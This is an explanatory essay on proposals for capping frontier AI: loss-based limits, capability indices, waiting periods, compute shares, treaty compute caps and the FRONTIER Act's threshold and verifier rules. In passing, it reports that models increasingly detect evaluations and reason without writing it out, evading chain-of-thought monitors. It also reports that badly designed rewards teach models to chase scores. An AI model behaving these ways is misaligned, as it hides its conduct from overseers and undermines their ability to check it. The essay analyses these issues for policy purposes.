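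OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-4o, from 2024, has a loss of 0.904 on this sample, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has a loss of 0.761. An unreleased model from the same month has a loss of 0.732. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, these are perplexities of about 2.5, 2.1 and 2.1. These numerically small differences separate a chatbot that many people found useful from systems that prove famous theorems.

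### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki published these figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He thinks most of what modern AI can do comes from training a very good predictor on a very large amount of data, and that progress in prediction is therefore the thing to track.

He expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be, and it's possible that nobody will be testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, and models to get better at detecting tests. So he proposed *common limits*, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete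 milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They could then go on to the next limit.

The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, and Pachocki did not propose it as the first limit. He left both the limit and the milestone to a future industry standard. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that when critics found problems, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam quickly replied that this wasn't a specific proposal.

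Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the idea in more political terms on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, and that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman added that the limits could rise with confidence in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow".

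A limit on loss differs from a limit relative to people because language models overtook people at guessing the next token years ago, so there is no useful human score to measure from. Someone would have to work out what a loss of 0.70 means for abilities such as research or persuasion. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as remarking that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

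Comparing companies is also hard because they cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, and the −ln(*p*) terms add up to 100 for each. If one company's software cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other's cuts it into 130, their losses are 1.0 and 0.77, and the second model seems much closer to any fixed limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a rule that ignored this difference would restrict Anthropic first.

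This problem is fairly easy to fix by dividing by the number of characters instead. Choosing the test text is harder. Rivals can't test their models on OpenAI's code if they can't see it, and a published text would soon end up in everyone's training data. A common limit would probably need a secret text and an outside body to run the test.

### How close is the 0.68–0.70 range?

AI could reach such a limit within months. METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

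The unreleased November model has another 0.032 to go before it reaches 0.70:

| | At the old rate | At the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.732 to 0.70 | 1.5 years | 2.5 months |
| From 0.732 to 0.68 | 2.4 years | 4 months |

OpenAI would enter the range in about February 2027 if the faster rate continues, and in spring 2028 if the earlier rate returns. An industry standard that takes a year to write might therefore be finished too late to set the first limit.

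The faster rate is open to doubt. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives estimates from about four to ten times the old rate, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz notes that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

In *gw's Shortform*, a forum post, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it benefited from two years of accumulated research all at once and had plenty of spare computing power to use. If so, the steep fall is mostly catching up and should slow down again. The timing fits, since the bend in METR's graph comes just before the release of the first model that benefited. The explanation also helps explain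 why Anthropic, which had no such gap, shows a gentler bend. Even so, Anthropic's rate of loss reduction more than doubled, from about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025 to about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026, if one includes its latest unreleased model.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, shows no matching break in 2026. Its creator, Epoch AI, finds that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. Developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning around that time.

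In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a reason for the difference, Techkoll reports. Models also differ in how well they use a long answer, for example by reasoning step by step, and improving this skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in the loss. If the researchers are right, loss and benchmark scores measure different abilities, and a limit on one could take effect years before or after a limit on the other.

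### Anthropic's objections to loss

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss is also attractive as a limit because it sums up many abilities in one number and doesn't max out as benchmarks do. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit could stop training early. Kaplan thinks loss reflects a model's capability far better than total training compute does, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his post by 机器之心.

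But loss misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared it with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, known as the AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
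| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic losses were measured on different texts, so the middle column can only be used to compare models from the same company. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much more capable. This is a strong objection to a limit based on loss alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's proposal, because he asked for limits based on perplexity *and other measurements*.

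Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change how training winds down, add a second training objective, or leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. None of these changes has to hurt the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a model look weak on the ECI is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about it. Zach Stein-Perlman had raised the same problem in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be easier to distort than the loss, though he agreed that deliberate sabotage would be trivially easy.

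Kaplan also worries that if pretraining is capped, companies will do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, or move ordinary next-token training into the later stage, where the limit doesn't count it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also points out that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Kaplan thinks heavy reinforcement learning is the more dangerous route. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want.

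As evidence, Kaplan gave the results of automated alignment audits on four Claude models that went through later training together. A lower score means less misbehaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the most capable, at 2.67. So the models with the strongest pretraining behaved best. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which could produce the same pattern. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and four models from one company are too small a sample to show much.

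OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a model with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it out, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts that this is happening, including in Anthropic's own models, but he expects monitors to improve along with the models they watch, and he fears unchecked reinforcement learning more. This disagreement affects the choice of measure, because someone who thinks pretraining creates the danger will want to limit loss, while someone who blames reinforcement learning will think that limit pushes companies to do more of it.

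### What Anthropic would track instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three things: a score for the finished model, such as the ECI; tests of whether the model can evade monitoring; and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people remain involved. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting such evaluators.

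机器之心's account of the proposal gives no score at which a company would have to stop. Such a score would also need an agreed scale. Anthropic adapted Epoch's index and added its own private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, as the reference page *Epoch AI* explains. The scores also have a margin of error. In November 2025, Epoch put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. A range that wide could leave honest assessors unsure for months whether a model near the limit had crossed it.

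The numerical commitment in Anthropic's plan is a waiting period. Since 30 November, the company has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters, Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Amodei also delayed pretraining the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment.

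### Slowing the research itself

Stein-Perlman thinks limits on models leave a serious gap. While a company waits below the limit, its researchers keep finding better algorithms. When the limit rises, or a rival steals their work, the next model can be far more capable than the last. He would rather limit the computing power used for AI research, or delay the use of new models in that research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has worked out several versions of this. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offered four options for the US government, which they think could require its companies to slow down today with little preparation:

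- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones, perhaps by making companies use all their chips to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (for example 70%) and for published safety work (for example 25%)
- a rule that companies may use a model in AI research only some months after it finished training, perhaps nine
- a maximum level of risk, such as 1% existential risk a month, with independent assessors to judge it.

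The authors call these ideas tentative. They would start with the simplest and work towards the risk limit, which they think is best in principle but hardest to run well. Their example figure of 1% a month is not especially strict. A company that took that risk every month would face about an 11% risk over a year, and if five companies did so independently, the combined risk would be about 45%.

The second option is very restrictive. If 70% of a company's chips serve customers and 25% do safety work, only 5% are left to make models more capable. In November, Dean and Larsen (2026) published a more detailed plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, that leaves more for capabilities. Their example company starts with 66% of its computing power going to capabilities (64% in research and 2% in customer use that feeds back into training). Under pacing, this falls to 20%, while customers get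 51%.

A company would log every job on its chips, recording the owner, the time, the model and the data. It would then separate capabilities work from everything else. Any job with a useful effect on capabilities would count as capabilities work, even if it also helped safety. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it claimed were not capabilities work, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen suggest including these reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, so that a false report would have legal consequences.

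They admit that basic auditing would fail against a company determined to cheat, for instance by renting chips elsewhere or mislabelling its research. They think auditors with stronger measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, the error is tolerable under a 20% cap but larger than the allowance under a 5% cap.

A cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities work also weakens as companies buy more chips. Cutting that share from 66% to 20% reduces capabilities work by a factor of 3.3, so a company that expanded its computing power 3.3-fold would be doing as much of it as before. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure capabilities too, perhaps with the ECI, and to adjust the shares as the scores rise.

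A rule could require companies to devote 25% of their computing power to safety by the time their best model scores 205 on the ECI. Anthropic's November model scores 186.3 on the company's own scale. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), the trend in METR's graph of these scores is about 29 points a year, at which rate Anthropic would reach 205 in about eight months. Its unreleased models improved faster between August and November, from 175.8 to 186.3, and at that pace would reach 205 in just over five months. This trigger would therefore leave companies some time to prepare, while AI Futures' version could apply now.

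### A cap that leading models have already passed

MIRI wants a much lower limit. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need monitoring, and later training of an existing model could use at most 10^23 FLOP. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient algorithms.

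The cap is one-hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws and one-tenth of the European one. By March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had already exceeded it more than tenfold. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one of that size.

The draft also requires governments to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. On Clark's assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would need two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so anyone below the chip limit would struggle to break the training cap. The two limits would also bring a great many universities and small firms under supervision.

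### Same measure, different level

The table sets the proposals side by side. The row with an ECI score of 205 is the hypothetical rule from above.

| Proposal | Measure | Level | Where leading models are now | What happens there | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Loss and other measures | Not set; he expects major new abilities at 0.68–0.70 | 0.732 (OpenAI, unreleased) | Wait for better monitoring | Not specified |
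| Kaplan | Loss, ECI, monitor evasion, AI's role in research | No score reported | AECI of 186.3 (Anthropic, unreleased) | Not specified | Evaluators inside the companies |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Time since training ended | 14 days; 60–90 in Amodei's proposed law | Applies to each new frontier model | Company may use the model in AI research | Evaluators inside the companies |
| AI Futures' waiting period | Time since training ended | About nine months | Would bar the newest models from AI research | Same | Auditors |
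| AI Futures' compute shares | Use of a company's chips | At least 70% for customers, 25% for safety | 19% for customers in Dean and Larsen's example | Company must reassign chips | Auditors with internal access |
| Safety share tied to ECI | ECI | 205 | AECI of 186.3 | 25% of chips go to safety | Outside testers |
| AI Futures' risk limit | Existential risk | For example, 1% a month | Assessors disagree | Company must lower the risk | Independent risk assessors |
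| MIRI's treaty | Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | Far above it since 2023 | Training is illegal | Governments, by tracking chips |

The waiting periods are the clearest example of agreement on a measure without agreement on its level. Anthropic and the AI Futures Project both want companies to wait before they use a new model for AI research. If capability rises by 29 AECI points a year, Anthropic's 14 days would hold back the best model in use by about one point, roughly a quarter of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would hold it back by five to seven points, and nine months would hold it back by about 22. A 14-day wait gives evaluators time to run tests, while a nine-month wait would substantially slow the research.

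Their choices follow from what they think a slowdown is for. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and that companies need to slow down enough to make those choices. Lifland thinks this would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal, citing MIRI's draft as one example. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind. Davidmanheim would go further and stop all training until developers have agreed on the rules.

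These critics think the time to act has already come, while OpenAI forecasts that the next dangerous range is a few months away. They could all accept the same loss curve, measured on the same secret text by the same auditor, and still set different limits. OpenAI could set the limit at a loss of 0.70, while someone who wanted a pause now would set it at or above 0.732, which the company's best model has already reached.

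Developers and campaigners also need to agree on when development can continue past the limit. Pachocki's milestone would let developers continue once they had better monitoring, but Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that continuing is safe. If he is right, a limit that developers may cross only with such evidence is close to a halt, whatever number they choose for it.

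### Can governments still verify a limit by counting chips?

Rival developers and campaigners can agree on a limit to AI capability, but less reliably than they could a few years ago. Treaties that rely on chips assume that a dangerous model needs a huge data centre, which is hard to hide. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP weakens that assumption. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls the news really bad for most proposed agreements of this kind.

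On Clark's assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 4,000 H100 chips a year. A run of 3 × 10^25 takes about 1,200, and a run of 10^25 about 400. Inspectors would probably notice a site with 100,000 chips from its power supply alone, but a few hundred chips would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the news less alarming. "Most" Claude models could exclude the strongest, and he guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, a copy would still take about 10^26 FLOP. It also helps inspectors that, according to Kaplan, companies use enormous amounts of compute on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, although a single run needs less than people assume. A secret project would need either the same research effort or someone else's results.

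*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement, would require developers to publish their advances in algorithms. It assumes that governments would be watching every group of chips large enough to use them. If a few hundred chips are enough, publication would give a secret project the algorithms it lacks. MIRI's draft is less vulnerable to this problem because its cap is already a hundred times lower than 10^26 and it would ban research into better algorithms. Governments would then have to police that research as well as hardware.

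Company-level pacing depends less on the size of any one run. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, auditors would count all of a company's chips, so ten small runs would use as much of the allowance as one large one. But the auditors can only count the chips of companies that let them in.

Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that a pause could not last as long as hoped in Plan A. A rough calculation supports this. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s can do about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, a quarter of what a 10^26 run needs. If training efficiency triples every year, then after about 15 months the site could match today's 10^26 run with a year of computing. If a ban on research slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, reaching that point would take nearly three and a half years.

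## Who sets the thresholds, and who may change them?

Legislatures wrote most of the compute thresholds, and developers wrote most of the capability thresholds. The rules for changing them vary more. The European Commission can raise or lower its 10^25 compute threshold, while the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the American threshold but not lower it. A developer can rewrite its own thresholds within weeks, without asking anyone outside the company.

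| Who decides | Rule | Who can start a change | Direction | Speed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature | California's 10^26 line | Legislators, with yearly advice from a state department | Either | Usually months | Either chamber; the governor |
| Congress | Hawley and Blumenthal's 10^26 line (proposed) | Energy Secretary, or Congress itself | Either | No set timetable | Either chamber; the president |
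| European Commission | EU's 10^25 line | Commission | Either | Months | Parliament or Council; EU courts |
| European Commission | Designation of a single model | Commission, sometimes after a warning from its scientific panel | Adds models | No set timetable | EU courts |
| US agency | FRONTIER Act's thresholds (proposed) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Probably a year or more | White House reviewers; Congress; courts |
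| Developer | Its own safety framework | The company | Either | Weeks | People inside the company |
| Outside verifier | FRONTIER Act's assessments (proposed) | Verifier | Can call precautions inadequate, but can't move a threshold | Days to months | Commerce can revoke its licence |
| Court | Review of an agency's definition | Someone whom the definition harms | Can cancel a change | Months to years | A higher court |

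### Numbers written into law

Only California's legislature can change the 10^26 figure in SB 53, by passing a bill that the governor signs. The state's Department of Technology will advise on the definition every year and may suggest a lower or higher figure.

The vetoed S.B. 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency set the compute threshold itself from January 2027. But *Legal Considerations* points out that the bill fixed the separate $100 million cost test, so only a new statute could have changed it. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cost test would still have exempted a run of that size, which costs about $31 million on Clark's assumptions.

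In 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal law that would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Energy Department for testing. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A joint resolution needs a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature, so changing the threshold would be nearly as hard as passing a new law.

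The senators had a reason to keep control of the threshold. Their bill would make it illegal to release a covered model without complying, with a fine of at least $1 million a day, so an official who lowered the threshold could have taken products off the market.

In California, a new threshold requires a vote of the legislature. The EU gave its executive more power to change the threshold. When better algorithms or hardware make the 10^25 threshold out of date, the Commission can amend it by *delegated act*, a regulation that updates parts of a law without a full legislative process. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

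The Commission can also designate a single model as posing systemic risk without changing the threshold for all models. The provider can challenge the designation in court or, after six months, ask for a reassessment.

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, answer them and publish a final version. *Legal Considerations* puts this at several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. Agencies can skip steps for good cause. Commerce waived the usual 30-day wait for an October 2023 rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process by statute or set a deadline.

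Companies can then challenge the new definition in court. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. The court upheld the rule in 2011 because the statute was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves which reading is better, even if the agency's is reasonable. Congress can still explicitly authorize an agency to define a term, but the agency then has only the power that the statute describes.

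### The FRONTIER Act's upward-only rule

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but it gives no power to lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

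The same section requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. If those advances let developers build dangerous models with less compute, the best level falls, but the Under Secretary can't lower the threshold to that level.

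Suppose the bill becomes law in January 2027, and that a model then needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP of training to give serious help with a biological weapon. If that requirement falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could build such a model below the 10^26 threshold after about eight months. The requirement would be down to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the first required review, in January 2029, and 2.5 × 10^24 by the second, in January 2031. At both reviews the Under Secretary could leave the threshold at 10^26 or raise it.

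After *Loper Bright*, a court would probably reject any argument by the Under Secretary that the duty to cover dangerous models implies a power to lower the threshold. The bill grants a power to raise it, and the only question it sets for each review is whether an increase is warranted.

Congress could lower the compute threshold itself, but until it did, states probably couldn't cover the models below it. The bill bans new state duties concerning catastrophic risk for anyone who trains an AI model, regardless of how much compute they use. On a plain reading, a company whose only model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would escape the federal duties because its model fell below the threshold, and any new state duties because the bill bans them.

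Letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it has a sensible purpose. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. As AI training runs grow, the 10^26 threshold will also cover more models that nobody is worried about, and an official with the power to raise it could exempt them. Start-ups would also know that no official could extend the duties to them without a vote in Congress. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, Ripon Advance reported. The rule would help keep that focus, which Sacks would probably like.

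But raising the threshold doesn't help with dangerous models that use little compute. By 2029 the Under Secretary could be dealing with a harmless model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a dangerous one trained with 3 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^27 would exempt the harmless model but still not cover the dangerous one. It would also exempt any dangerous model trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

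If the sponsors mainly want to protect small firms, they could let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold but not the financial ones. A developer below the financial thresholds might then have to publish transparency reports but wouldn't need an audit. Congress could still cancel a new regulation by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act.

An Under Secretary who disliked the Act could also use an upward-only power to weaken it deliberately, by raising the threshold to 10^28 and exempting nearly everyone. The official would have to argue that the new threshold best covered the dangerous models, and a court might reject that argument, but only if somebody sued. The exempted companies wouldn't, and a safety group might struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require. Even if the rule allowed changes in both directions, courts would probably hear more challenges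 to decreases, because newly covered companies could easily show that the change had cost them money.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The FRONTIER Act would define which companies it covers but let them decide which capabilities count as dangerous. A large developer would have to publish its risk thresholds, test its models against them, and use the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. It would also have to hire a third party to assess the risk of exceeding the thresholds.

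In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta chooses which threat scenarios it considers potentially catastrophic and sets its thresholds by how far a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying one out. Another company would be free to list fewer scenarios or require a larger contribution.

The bill would limit this freedom somewhat. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including their risk thresholds, and review them every year. These requirements could at least stop developers from publishing vague frameworks. Bullock complains that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

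The bill is less clear on whether the Under Secretary could also set the level. A federal rule might, for example, require every developer to restrict a model that doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen. A developer would object that the bill calls for the thresholds "utilized by such developer", which suggests that Congress left the choice to the company. If the sponsors want the government to be able to set levels, they should say so in the bill, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a law.

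An advantage of self-set thresholds is that a developer can change them as soon as it discovers a new danger. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* a "living document" and published five versions of it between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An agency could hardly finish a single rule in that time.

It can also change a promise as soon as keeping it becomes inconvenient. The first of those five versions dropped Anthropic's unconditional commitment to pause. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that made a material change to its framework would have 30 days to publish a justification, but the change wouldn't need anyone's approval.

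### Who checks the auditors?

The FRONTIER Act would add a licensed verifier for the very largest developers. The idea of compulsory outside audits came from Illinois. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described the earlier federal draft as a dramatic expansion of that idea. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company keeps its own promises, while the federal verifier would also weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk.

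To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. If a model that the verifier had assessed turned out to lack acceptable protection, the verifier would lose its licence, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a good reason to report problems.

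Lawsuits would give licensed verifiers much less reason to be careful, because the bill makes them immune unless wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. A victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity might attract more firms to the work, but the quality of the assessments would then depend heavily on how strictly Commerce enforces the licences.

Bullock warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to be lenient under Anthropic's leaked draft, and expects the same in Illinois. The state requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and have "demonstrated competence", but doesn't explicitly empower any agency to define these requirements. Only the possibility of a later lawsuit would discourage a company from hiring an auditor that approves its work without scrutiny.

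According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's draft would require evaluators only to register with Commerce, and would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That rule would prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but evaluators would still want the next contract. An evaluator with three clients that each pay $4 million a year, for example, would lose a third of its income if a harsh report drove one away.

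The FRONTIER Act doesn't fully solve this problem either, because developers would still choose their verifiers. Only a few companies are large enough to need one, so each client would matter a lot to a verifier. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the verifiers' capacity and independence.

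According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. This is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier positions. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as needed. In its June 2026 framework, it warned that companies might go "evaluator shopping", and suggested exploring licences, having the government rate evaluators, and randomly assigning highly rated ones to developers. After the leak, Anthony Cimino said in a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz that Anthropic would make it clearer that states keep a role in setting evaluator standards.

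Some states already want that role. Hashim reported in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that states were discussing auditor accreditation and safety standards in May 2026. A Massachusetts proposal would require an independent evaluation every four months. Anthropic disagreed with other technology companies about it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The FRONTIER Act would override such rules, so states would have to rely on Commerce to keep auditors honest.

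There are also good arguments against strict licensing. Few organisations can do this work, and a demanding application could keep new ones out. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client, so it would never begin if Commerce licensed nobody. An administration could also threaten to revoke the licence of a verifier whose conclusions it disliked.

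Assigning evaluators to developers at random would help with leniency even without a strict licence, because an evaluator has less reason to please a developer that can't choose whether to hire it again. Someone would still have to decide which evaluators are eligible, but that could require less than approving every part of their methods.

Khan suggests that the government could assess the frontier laboratories itself, since there are only about five, and that it might be faster and more independent than a private industry that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic also thinks government evaluators could eventually supplement or replace private ones. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on the laboratories for business, but they might be slow if they lacked staff, and officials could come under pressure from the White House. The FRONTIER Act would have Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appoint the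 Under Secretary, and Bullock notes that Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

### What can the model do, and how much risk is acceptable?

Some of these disputes are about facts and some are about values. Whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen is a technical question that experts can investigate by testing the model. The value questions include how large a chance of an epidemic people should accept in return for a useful product, and who should bear that risk. A model's customers and its developer's shareholders get most of the benefit, but an epidemic could kill people who have never used the model.

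The FRONTIER Act's test for verifiers combines both kinds of question. Suppose a verifier estimates that a model is worth $30 billion a year to society and adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people. If the verifier counts each death as a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, and the model passes. A second verifier accepts these estimates but counts each death in a mass catastrophe five times as heavily, because society might not recover. The expected loss is then $50 billion a year, so the model fails, and more testing wouldn't settle the verifiers' disagreement.

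The bill doesn't choose between those weightings, although the Under Secretary's regulations might. If they don't, a private firm chosen by the developer would. Congress would meanwhile fix the compute threshold, a technical number likely to go out of date quickly. It would be more sensible for legislators to decide how much risk is acceptable and for an agency to keep the compute thresholds and tests up to date.

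That division might also be safer in court. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only to fill in the details. The Supreme Court hasn't adopted his view. *Legal Considerations* suggests that if it did, a law that let an agency define "frontier model" might have to give the agency meaningful guidance on the definition.

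Developers can fairly reply that they know their models best and that an ignorant regulator will set thresholds at the wrong level. This is a good reason to consult them on the technical question, but a weaker one for letting them decide alone, because outsiders with enough access can learn a great deal, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's work on automated research. Technical knowledge also gives a company no special authority over how much risk other people should bear.

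Bullock sees the government's lack of expertise as a reason to start early. He thinks AI could raise extremely serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two, and that only the federal government could handle the regulation this would require. An agency can't acquire the staff and experience in a few months, so he wants Congress to start building that capacity now, even if Commerce does a poor job at first.

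After the Fable 5 export controls, Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about giving an agency too much discretion. One option in its June framework would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act if paperwork was missing, if an evaluation was inadequate, or if either the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but if the developer and a qualified evaluator both called a dangerous model safe, the agency couldn't act on its own judgement that the model was dangerous. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and defend them quickly in court would also discourage abuse, while still letting the agency disagree with both the developer and the evaluator.

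## Why do people who accept the same evidence choose different triggers?

People who accept the same evidence about a model can still disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, how much harm a restriction would do, and how likely the model was to be dangerous before any testing. A short calculation shows that these differences can lead reasonable people to choose very different triggers. They don't explain every dispute, though, since some of the fiercest in 2026 were between people who had already accepted roughly the same threshold.

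### A simple decision model

Suppose that restricting a model costs *C*, that a catastrophe would cost *L*, and that the restriction would prevent it. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe without the restriction, restricting is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*

The trigger is therefore a probability of *C* ÷ *L*.

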